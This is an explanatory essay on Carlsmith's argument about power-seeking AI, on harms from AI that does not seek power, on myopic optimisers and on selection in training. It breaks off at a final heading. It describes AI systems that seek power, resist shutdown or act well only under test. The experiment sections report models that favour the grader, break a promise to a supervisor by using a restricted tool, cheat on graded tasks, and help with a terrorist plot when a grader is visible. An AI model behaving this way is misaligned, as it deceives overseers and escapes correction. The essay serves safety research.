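# Catastrophic AI risk from systems that lack planning or strategic awareness

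## What an APS system is, and the argument built on it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Much of the worry concerns artificial agents that make plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and take that power against the wishes of their builders. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, turns this worry into an argument with six premises and assigns a probability to each. It calls systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness "APS" systems.

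AI might also do enormous harm without an APS system. For instance, people could use a capable tool to harm others, or many simple programs could interact in a way that nobody foresaw. How much of this Carlsmith's argument leaves out depends on what counts as an APS system, which is surprising in some cases, and on how bad an outcome has to be to count as existential.

### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

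A catastrophe is harm on a global scale, and it is existential if the world cannot recover from it. Carlsmith takes the idea of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith describes it as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach.

Besides the obvious case of extinction, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider two outcomes that leave people alive. One is a collapse from which civilisation can never rebuild. The other is a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's course, which could happen even if people were materially comfortable. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for severe disruption is not yet evidence for any of the three outcomes. For example, someone who argues that AI could crash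 the world's financial system still has to explain why people would fail to rebuild it.

The concept of existential catastrophe is imprecise, as Carlsmith admits in a footnote. If a future counts as "open" whenever somebody could choose it, then a world under permanent tyranny still has wonderful futures open to it, because the tyrants could relent. If each future instead counts in proportion to its probability, then bad news alone can be an existential catastrophe, such as the discovery that the universe is much smaller than astronomers thought. He leaves the problem unsolved. It matters little for extinction, but more for a society that drifts into a bad state while keeping, in principle, the ability to turn back.

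### The three properties

Carlsmith defines a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military or political strategy. This is a lower bar than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", since excelling in a single field could be enough. He set it low deliberately, accepting that it would include some systems too weak to pose much of a threat.

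Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. The standard example is a person who works out how to get from New York to San Francisco and then goes, or who considers the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down. Such a planner has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and it picks an action whose outcome scores well by its own criteria. A machine can use any algorithm to do this, as long as it comes close enough that an observer can predict its behaviour correctly by treating it as a planner.

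A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could say, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. The system must also use that knowledge when it plans.

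Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the report, proposed replacing the three conditions with one in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a questionnaire to which Carlsmith added replies. Under Garfinkel's definition, an APS system is one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith liked the simplicity but kept his own wording. He had defined capability relative to *today's* world so that a system could still count as APS in a later world where much stronger defences allowed it little power. Garfinkel's wording would also cover an oracle, a system that can work out a route to power on request but pursues no objective of its own.

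### Which systems qualify

A thermostat keeps a room warm and a forest fire reliably turns trees into ash, but neither plans. Carlsmith includes such cases because fires, in particular, satisfy many looser definitions of agency by bringing about the same kind of outcome from a wide range of starting points. Fires don't count as planning because they have no model of the world that they use to choose what to do. Balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random don't count for the same reason.

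AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, plans by looking ahead through possible moves and choosing those that lead towards a win. MuZero, a successor, also plans, using a model of chess, Go or an Atari game that it learns for itself. But AlphaGo's model covers only the Go board. It doesn't represent money, electricity or the engineers who run the program, so AlphaGo cannot plan to acquire more money or electricity or to deceive the engineers. It has no strategic awareness, and playing Go well confers little power. Carlsmith put self-driving cars in the same class, though he said he had not investigated them. As he understood them in 2021, they combined route-finding on a limited map of the world with short-range predictions about traffic. He left AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, undecided because its long and flexible campaigns look like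 planning, but he could not tell whether it represents their distant consequences at all.

Language models are hard to classify. A system like GPT-3 may write an excellent business plan when asked for one, but this is not agentic planning, because the system does not produce the plan to further an objective of its own. It may still plan internally, and its text alone is not enough to tell whether it does. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith made the distinction again for newer models, writing that an AI can be capable of planning without a plan driving its output. So a tool that designs an attack can fall outside the definition, however good the design, if a person supplies the objective and carries out the attack.

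Other systems fall inside it that a reader might expect to find outside. Carlsmith gives a long list of things he does not require, and several of them matter a great deal for the question of which dangers his argument omits:

- The system's goals can be short-term, complicated or changeable. It needs no explicit formula for what it values, and nobody has to find it useful to describe it as maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted value of outcomes.
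- It can plan in single episodes. A system that wakes up for one task, plans, finishes and wants nothing further can qualify, as can one that plans for a single action.
- It can be confined to answering questions, with no robot body and no access to the internet.
- It need not learn after deployment or modify itself.
- It can consist of many parts, none of which plans.

The last of these is the least intuitive. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term strategy. One program predicts how a plan would affect earnings, a second generates plans that the first will rate highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into jobs for further systems. No single program has the goal of enriching the company, but together they form an agentic planner with strategic awareness, because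 someone combined them for that purpose.

Garfinkel was uneasy about stretching one concept so far. His example in the Open Philanthropy questionnaire was the International Space Station, which thousands of people with different skills built using many separate pieces of software. He thought that if AI comes to do engineering this way, the design and failure of institutions may be a better guide than human psychology, and the danger may come more from how people connect the models than from how they trained each one. He suggested a definition that excludes a loose network of thousands of distinct models. Carlsmith partly agreed, replying that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicts its behaviour as if it were a very large human will often be wrong. He kept modular systems in his definition because he did not want readers to expect modularity and conclude that none of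 the problems he described would arise.

Whether the argument covers a collection of simple interacting systems depends on whether the collection as a whole behaves like a planner. This makes the boundary less useful than it first appears.

### The dispute over planning

Garfinkel and Carlsmith also disagreed about what planning is, and the disagreement moves real systems across the line.

Garfinkel starts from the idea of a policy, the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A system can improve its policy by learning from trials in the real world or from a simulation. He calls it planning when the simulation is internal to the system. One necessary sign of planning is that the system gets better at some tasks without any new experience, as a person with errands to run will find a shorter route given five minutes to think. AlphaGo passes this test because it carries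 out a tree search, playing out many possible continuations before each move, and a longer search tends to give a better move. Without the search, AlphaGo is a neural network that takes the board position as input and returns a move in one pass, so more time does not help it. Garfinkel concludes that this version does not plan, and he at first extended the point to every feedforward network with frozen weights, regardless of size or length of training. Such a network sends its input once through a fixed series of layers and does not learn as it runs.

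On Carlsmith's account this is the wrong test, because what matters is whether the system decides what to do by modelling the effects of its actions. A fixed network could in principle do that within a single pass. It might represent several possible actions, estimate where each would lead, and choose accordingly, while its overall rule from inputs to outputs stayed the same.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith moved closer to agreement in a later exchange of comments. Garfinkel allowed that, on a looser conception of planning, a feedforward network could plan if it had a huge number of layers, far more than eight. Carlsmith agreed that shallow networks probably do little planning. He also granted that a system that can improve its own policy just by thinking poses an extra danger, because its behaviour can change without new outside data.

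The two also gave different reasons for caring. Carlsmith argues that a planner with strategic awareness can notice that power would help it and act on that. Garfinkel is more concerned that planning can hide the warning signs. He imagines a Bond villain who could learn to take over the world only by trial and error, the way people learn to ride a bicycle. Somebody would stop him early on. A villain who can rehearse in his head gives no such warning, and neither does a system that rehearses inside a simulation its developers cannot read.

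Garfinkel adds that, in principle, learning can produce any behaviour that planning can. A chess program that never looks ahead will still learn to protect its queen if it plays enough games. Similarly, a system might learn to acquire resources without any planning. Carlsmith accepts this possibility but doubts that learned habits would work well in unfamiliar situations. He finds it hard to see how a system could land on a new planet and build a working car from strange materials without modelling the effects of its actions.

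On Garfinkel's stricter notion of planning, a fair number of capable systems are not planners, and some of them might still be dangerous. Carlsmith's notion covers more systems, but an outsider often can't tell from a system's architecture or output whether it qualifies. Carlsmith's own notion is the fair one to use when asking what his argument leaves out. On that notion, the fact that a system is only a feedforward network, or only predicts text, does not establish that it isn't a planner.

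### Misalignment and PS-alignment

The danger Carlsmith sees in APS systems comes from what he calls misaligned power-seeking, which is not part of the definition of an APS system. Behaviour is misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it stems from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, but its objective may be fine. An AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns would be behaving in a misaligned way if faulty objectives led it to send power only to town A during certain storms. People in town B might die as a result, but the system would not be seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to take it off the grid.

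A system is "fully PS-aligned" if it never engages in misaligned power-seeking on any input that the physical conditions of the universe allow. It is "practically PS-aligned" if it never does so on the inputs it will actually receive. Inputs are whatever reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, so tampering with its internals does not count. Practical PS-alignment is the property that keeps people safe, and it depends on circumstances as well as on the system. For example, a system that would seize power only if it were given control of an army is practically PS-aligned as long as nobody gives it that control. Carlsmith expects that a strategically aware planner with faulty objectives will usually fall short of full PS-alignment, because power helps with nearly any goal, a thesis known as instrumental convergence.

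### The six premises

The argument runs up to the year 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the figures multiply.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
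| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways that do high-impact damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without revising his probabilities for the individual premises. He never claimed much precision. He got about 1% when he multiplied his low-end guesses for every premise and about 40% when he multiplied his high-end guesses.

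Premise 2 uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables, and flammable wood is the only material available, they have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a fire. Similarly, developers might build strategically aware planners because those are the cheapest way to get something else they want. The 20% chance Carlsmith gives to the premise being false mostly covers worlds where collections of specialised systems do the work without together forming an APS system. In those worlds, he writes, the specialised systems would be "basically the only game in town". His argument doesn't include an estimate of the danger in those worlds.

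He gives premise 3 a low probability because he is unsure how difficult practical PS-alignment will be, though he expects *full* PS-alignment to be very difficult. Training might remove most tendencies to seek power, testing might expose many of those that remain, and developers have their own reasons to avoid a system that could act against them.

Premise 4 sets the threshold for "high-impact" at $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. This is the total from all misaligned power-seeking, so a laboratory that catches a program opening a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down has not made the premise true. For comparison, Carlsmith cites costs of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone. Covid-19 cost the United States sixteen times the threshold without destroying humanity's long-term potential, so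 the threshold is far below an existential catastrophe. Premise 5 covers the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the end of human control, and Carlsmith puts the chance of that step at 40%.

Damage also counts toward the threshold only if it comes from systems that seek power because of faulty objectives. If trading programs that don't seek power caused $10 trillion in losses, those losses would not help satisfy premise 4.

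In the Open Philanthropy questionnaire, Garfinkel said he had trouble picturing what premise 5 describes. Carlsmith answered that he mainly imagines AI systems killing people, imprisoning them, or leaving them without the resources to pursue their ends. Garfinkel then raised the society in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where copies of human minds running on computers dominate the economy. Carlsmith would call it an edge case of his definition that might matter in practice if those copies had gained all the power through voluntary trade and most people, on reflection, would not have wanted this.

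Carlsmith describes his argument at the start as one version of the worry among others. His 5% estimate excludes cases where AI puts power in the wrong human hands and cases where misalignment causes an existential catastrophe without any power-seeking. Sienicki and Sienicki, who cite him on autonomous systems, treat human misuse, organisational failure, competitive deployment and gradual dependence as separate pathways with separate causes. Carlsmith chose a narrower subject, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and focuses on power-seeking because he thinks people would find it much easier to notice and stop a system that does not fight to keep its power.

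## Why harm without power-seeking is said to be correctable

Carlsmith accepts that AI could do a great deal of harm without seeking power. His claim is that people could stop such harm in time. He makes the case in a few sentences near the start of his report, but a lot rests on it, because it is his reason for building the six premises around power-seeking. The steps of this correction argument are:

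1. An AI system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has.
2. If people try to take that power away, the system will not try to keep it. This is true by definition, since trying to keep power is a form of seeking it.
3. So people should notice the problem, contain it and correct it before it becomes existential.

Carlsmith concludes cautiously that "it's much harder to see why humans would fail" to do these things when the system is not seeking power.

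### Passive and adversarial harm

Carlsmith illustrates a limited harm with a grid AI that leaves town B without power during certain storms. The system controls only the grid, so it can't cut off a town that gets its electricity elsewhere. People in town B notice as soon as the lights go out. Engineers can then run the grid by hand, restore power and replace the software, and the system does nothing to stop them. Carlsmith concludes that a fault like this doesn't threaten humanity's whole future.

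In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk from March 2022, Carlsmith compares AI failures that don't involve power-seeking to accidents with older technology. A crashed plane, he says, just sits there. Radioactive contamination is worse because it spreads and is hard to clean up, but it does not react to the clean-up crew. A power-seeking AI, by contrast, would be an adversary that could anticipate people's response and act first.

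The difference also matters before an accident, during testing. Engineers can trust tests of a plane because it performs the same whether or not it is being tested. A strategically aware system that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over. Carlsmith thinks the closest comparison in existing engineering is computer security, where people have to anticipate an opponent's strategies. Most other technologies became safe after people learned from many crashes and explosions, and passive failures allow that kind of learning.

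People also have good reasons to correct passive failures. In the talk, Carlsmith imagines a cleaning robot that kills its owners' cats. The maker would recall it, and would probably have noticed the problem before selling any. Carlsmith's report estimates that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith also mentions that countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents, plausibly by more than was good for them, and that people have held back from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons. He gives these examples to show that people might manage to correct even power-seeking AI, and they apply more strongly to systems that don't resist correction.

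The harms AI had caused by 2024 fit the argument. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that self-driving cars have killed pedestrians and that AI-generated images have been used in misinformation campaigns. They say neither comes close to a global catastrophe, and they think AI systems would probably need much more power to cause one.

However, a system can have a lot of power without seeking it. Bales and colleagues point out that people may hand over power because the system is useful, as when a military lets an AI control its drones. If one system ran the grids of a whole continent, the fault that cut off town B's electricity could cut off hundreds of millions of people. The limit in step 1 is only as strict as people make it, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that they can take the power back.

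### What correction depends on

Carlsmith does not spell out when people can take the power back. His argument depends on four conditions:

- The harm is slow enough to stop.
- Nobody else with power protects the system.
- People stay able and willing to withdraw the system.
- The harm does not spread by itself.

People need time to notice a problem, agree on what to do and do it, even when nothing resists them. When a dam bursts, the engineers may know exactly what went wrong, but the town downstream floods before they can act. Carlsmith lists speed among the ways that correction could fail for power-seeking AI. If AI capabilities grow very quickly, people get less experience with failures and less time to put remedies in place, and the same would be true for systems that don't seek power. But some fast harms stop by themselves, as a flood does when the reservoir is empty. To be existential,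 such a harm would have to do permanent damage on a global scale before it stopped, and very few accidents could do that.

The correction argument rules out resistance by the AI system, but people may resist correction on its behalf. For decades, tobacco companies defended their product by disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer. People could likewise use lawyers or soldiers to defend an AI system that makes its owners rich or keeps a government in office. The argument is weakest when the owner wants the harm, because the person best placed to correct the system then does not want to.

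A harmful technology can also survive because people depend on it. Carlsmith's example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. When he wrote in 2021, the problem was still getting worse. This is partly because oil companies have defended their product, as tobacco companies did, but also because billions of people rely on the energy, and a country that cuts its emissions bears the cost while the whole world shares the benefit.

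Carlsmith uses climate change to explain why warnings might not be enough to save people from power-seeking AI, but climate change involves no AI adversary. Several other obstacles he describes don't require one either. Each decision to deploy a risky system may add only a little danger, so nobody has much reason to hold back, even as the small risks add up. A developer who pays for a safer method may lose ground to rivals who don't. People may also decide that removing a system would do more harm than keeping it. In his example, a power-seeking AI has made so many backup copies of itself that people would have to shut down the internet to get rid of it. Removing a system with no backups could also be very disruptive if hospitals, banks and power stations had come to rely on it.

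Carlsmith is also fairly pessimistic about how much people learn from disasters. In the talk he said that people he knew who worked on preventing the next big pandemic had been disappointed by how governments responded to the warning of Covid-19. But climate change may be an unusually hard case, because the harm from carbon emissions is delayed and hardly any of it falls on the emitter. Carlsmith notes that harm from AI might be more immediate, more direct and easier to attribute, which would help people act.

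Partial cleanup helps much less when a harm spreads by itself. A crew that removes half the contaminated soil from a site has half the job left. But water hyacinth, a floating plant that has choked lakes in Africa and Asia, grows back from whatever a crew leaves behind. If it doubles the area it covers every two weeks, a crew that clears half of it will face the original area again two weeks later. People have to remove it faster than it grows, and every delay makes that harder. A harm like this also undermines step 1 of the correction argument, because its size no longer depends on how much power the system had at the beginning.

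### Viruses as a closer analogy

Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that nuclear contamination is not the best comparison for power-seeking AI. Pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (hypothetical microscopic machines that copy themselves without limit) are closer because they replicate. He still distinguishes them from power-seeking AI because they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence; a virus, for example, cannot study quarantine rules to find a loophole.

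This is a good reason to think that a power-seeking AI would be harder to stop than a virus, but it doesn't show that people can always stop a virus. Later in the report, Carlsmith considers an engineered virus with a significant chance of killing nearly everyone on Earth if it escaped. He argues that its storage facility, unlike a bridge, should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, and he finds the safety record of the most secure biological laboratories and nuclear facilities far from comforting. In the talk, he said that no laboratory today is secure enough to hold a virus that would kill everyone.

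Carlsmith uses the example of an escaped virus to show how careful people should be with power-seeking AI. But a virus makes no plans and has no model of what power would do for it. If such a virus could kill everyone, then something can cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power in his sense.

Self-spreading software has so far done far less damage than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's premise 4. WannaCry, a malicious program that copied itself from computer to computer, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, according to a figure cited in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025).

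### Unlikely or impossible

Someone might take the correction argument to show that harm without power-seeking is much less likely to become existential, or to support the far stronger claim that it cannot.

The claim about likelihood can hold even if some of the conditions fail. Dams have burst, tobacco companies have stalled efforts to cut smoking, weeds have grown back and emissions have risen, but none of this has yet destroyed humanity's long-term potential. When one condition fails, the others often give people another chance. Many countries eventually cut smoking despite the companies. An AI system that does not seek power also won't use a delay to strengthen its position, so people who fail to correct it this year may be able to try again next year. Carlsmith's wording fits this weaker claim, because he calls power-seeking the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended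 AI behaviour, which leaves room for less salient ones.

To prove that harm without power-seeking *cannot* be existential, someone would have to show that all four conditions hold for every system people ever deploy. A single exception would refute the claim, and the engineered virus illustrates what one could look like.

Bales gives a different reason to doubt the impossibility claim. He assumes a future in which no AI agent pursues a goal insatiably, no single actor dominates the world, and change is slow enough for people to engage with it. Even then, he argues, AI could cause several harms in the same period, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment, and these could interact to do much more damage than they would separately. This makes correction harder, because the people who deal with one harm rely on institutions that another may have damaged. For example, a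 health service that could normally cope with a cyberattack might not cope during a pandemic.

Bales claims only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately leaves out the good that AI might do, such as strengthening cyber defence, and he gives no probability. His argument therefore counts against the view that such a catastrophe is impossible, but not against the view that it is much less likely.

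Even the weaker claim does not settle how much risk Carlsmith's estimate leaves out, because it compares individual failures, and the total risk also depends on how many there are. Suppose a failure without power-seeking is a hundred times less likely to become existential than a power-seeking one. If failures without power-seeking are a hundred times as common, the two kinds add about the same risk. Carlsmith expects non-APS systems to play a key role in the economy whatever happens, which would give them many chances to fail.

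How often correction would fail also depends on the mechanism, and each of the main routes to catastrophe without power-seeking makes at least one of the four conditions harder to meet. Selection can favour programs that copy themselves, which then spread harm without anyone's help. A person who directs a capable tool against others will protect the tool. AI systems that react to one another within milliseconds may leave people no time to step in. Companies and governments under competitive pressure may hand over decisions that they later can't take back without falling behind. When thousands of organisations rely on the same model, one error can reach all of them before anybody notices, and they may have no replacement. Even a strategically aware planner with no tendency to seek power could do lasting harm if nobody were able and willing to switch it off.

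## Short-horizon optimisers and processes of selection

A system that optimises only for the next few minutes can still meet Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, and a process that selects among such systems can have long-run effects that none of them aimed at. Some researchers have proposed short horizons as a safety measure because gaining and using power takes time, so a short-sighted system seems unlikely to take over the world.

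### What myopia means

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The usual objective is a discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on up to a horizon of T steps. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, while at γ = 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for only 1%.

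A system is myopic if T is small or γ is close to zero. If T = 1 or γ = 0, only r₀ counts. People also call a system myopic if it adds up rewards over a single episode, such as one game or one programming task, and ignores everything after that. An episode can last a second or a month, so it matters which horizon someone means.

Some myopic systems, such as models that only predict, don't plan at all. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a medical model that predicted a low risk from pneumonia for asthmatic patients. Their risk was low because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If doctors had relied on the prediction and relaxed the treatment, patients could have died, even though the model's only objective was to predict accurately.

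Other myopic systems do plan, and Carlsmith's APS definition does not exclude them. A trading system, for example, might have one day to make as much money as possible. If extra computing power would raise its afternoon profits, and the system can work this out, it has a reason to acquire that power in the morning. Such a system is strategically aware even though it gives no weight to anything after that day.

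The short horizon changes the danger because power is useful to the trading system only if it brings a benefit before the day ends. The system gains nothing by behaving well for a year to be trusted with more, or by defending its position overnight. It is therefore more likely to misbehave early, where people can see it and respond. This is reassuring unless the system can do something irreversible within the day, which depends on how capable it is and what people have connected it to.

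A learner can also be myopic while the process that selects it is not. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without planning to. The drug kills the susceptible ones, the resistant ones multiply, and after enough courses of treatment the drug stops working. Something similar can happen when people choose among AI systems by their results.

### How selection can favour a change in the user

Suppose a recommender system shows a user one item at each of ten steps. The user clicks on content A with probability 0.4. The user clicks on content B with probability 0.3 the first time, but seeing it changes the user's tastes, and from then on the user clicks on B with probability 0.7.

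A learner that judges each step separately compares 0.4 with 0.3 and shows A, which averages 4.0 clicks over ten steps. A recommender that always shows B averages 0.3 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.6. If a company runs many recommenders, some that always show A and some that always show B, and keeps those with the most total clicks, it will keep the ones that show B. None of these recommenders needs a model of how tastes change, and the company may never learn why the ones it keeps get more clicks.

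This can happen even over a short horizon. Over two steps, B is already ahead, with 1.0 expected clicks to 0.8. A learner that discounts future clicks will choose B once its discount factor γ exceeds about 0.25, which is very low for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Even a learner with γ = 0 may end up showing B. Trying B once at random changes the user, which makes B the better choice at every later step. Myopia removes the reason to change the user, but the learner can still do so by accident. Krueger and colleagues draw the same distinction in a footnote, and they don't think every such change is bad, since good arguments change people's preferences too.

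### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. The change can be desirable, as when an effective collision alarm reduces collisions and so changes the data it receives. It is a problem when the algorithm scores better by changing the task than by doing it. For example, a news recommender might predict clicks more accurately because it has driven away the readers who were hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to make such a change *present* whenever the change would improve the score, and *hidden* if the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent.

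"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes two very small tests of when a hidden incentive starts to affect a model's behaviour. In the first, a model predicts two numbers that are both zero on average, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. The model can therefore accept a worse score now in return for a better one later.

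In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating adds one point to the next reward. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to zero, so the agent should defect every time.

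With ordinary training, the learners nearly always favoured immediate results. The researchers then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains several learners in parallel and, after a set interval, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still had γ = 0, and the measure of success had not changed. But with large populations, the agents often cooperated with their future selves, and the models in the prediction test often gave up immediate accuracy for later accuracy. This was more common in larger populations because they were more likely to contain a learner that happened to act far-sightedly, which the copying step then spread through the population.

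The effect appeared even when copying took place after every step, which a longer time horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation also contributed. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so cooperators tend to find themselves in good situations and look successful. They tested this without a population, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, the supposedly myopic agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

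The proposed remedy was to move the learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited whichever learner arrived next. This brought behaviour close to normal in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations.

They also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article raises a user's interest in the topic, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster and also changed the users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit their influence on users. Moving learners between environments didn't reduce the extra change in this experiment.

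Since Krueger and colleagues wrote the changing tastes into the simulation, it can't show how easily real people change. More recent evidence from real platforms gives the worry mixed support at best. During the 2020 US election, academic researchers working with Meta switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from a ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. Three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of ranked feeds, and tastes in entertainment may be easier to change than political attitudes. Still, the experiment counts against the idea that a feed can quickly remake its users. People also get bored, hear from friends and leave platforms they dislike, which limits how far a recommender can influence them.

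### Training as selection

Reinforcement learning is a process of selection. It makes outputs that earn high rewards more common, along with any other traits those outputs happen to have. Biologists describe selection with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the equation sets the change in a trait's average value equal to the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones are long. Half of all its answers are then long. If training raises the share of correct answers to three-quarters, the share of long answers rises to 55%, although nobody rewarded length. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a toy system where reward depends only on an action's quality. A trait spread if it correlated positively with quality and declined if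 it correlated negatively, and both changes closely matched the Price equation. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

Selection among copies can also favour behaviour that lowers a single copy's chance of survival. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies an evolutionary model from the economists Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo to AI agents, with users' rewards determining which copies of an agent survive. All the copies in a generation face the same conditions. Suppose users reward action X in 70% of generations and action Y in the rest, and only copies that took the rewarded action survive, each leaving two successors. A single copy is most likely to survive if it chooses X, but a lineage in which every copy chooses X will die out the first time users reward Y. A lineage that mixes X and Y 70 to 30 grows by about 9% per generation in the long run, faster than any other mixture.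 After many generations, most of the survivors will belong to lineages that mix the two actions, even though no agent reasoned about long-run growth.

The trait that most worries safety researchers is attention to the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. A model that works out what the grader checks can score well on almost any task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for separating the training pressures that change a trait. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, working out what the grader checks can help a model on many programming tests, unlike a trick that works on only one. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model, where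 reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate if the training is diverse enough, even when it is very rare at the start.

### Experiments on reward-seeking

What a model's developers want and what its grader rewards are usually the same, so it is difficult to tell which the model is following. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of fake articles, textbooks and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain programming style while users or developers prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it associates with the grader, the model is sensitive to what it thinks the grader rewards.

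The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the model's preferences changed much less, so training had not simply made it more obedient to everyone.

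The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also tests honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The late version's rate before it had read any of the documents was close to 87%, so the documents mostly made it more honest when it had learned that honesty was rewarded. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model was trustworthy.

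*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, as the theory about diversity would suggest, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. It seems that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but doesn't always do so.

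Harmful behaviour learned in training can also be confined to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, in which Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. The model readily cheated on graded tasks, including a replica of the conditions behind the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. It refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but it could be induced to help if the prompt said a grader would score the answer and the grader was clearly visible.

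How dangerous a reward-seeker could become depends on its horizon. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as one that aims for a high reward in the current episode. This short-horizon planner is an APS system if it is capable and strategically aware enough. It might try to take control of the scoring process, which would be power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. Other reward-seekers want approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later, so they are not myopic. Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish the two kinds, since both follow the grader while they are being graded. Their results therefore show that training can strengthen a model's sensitivity to reward, but not how far ahead the model looks.

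### Making the horizon short on purpose

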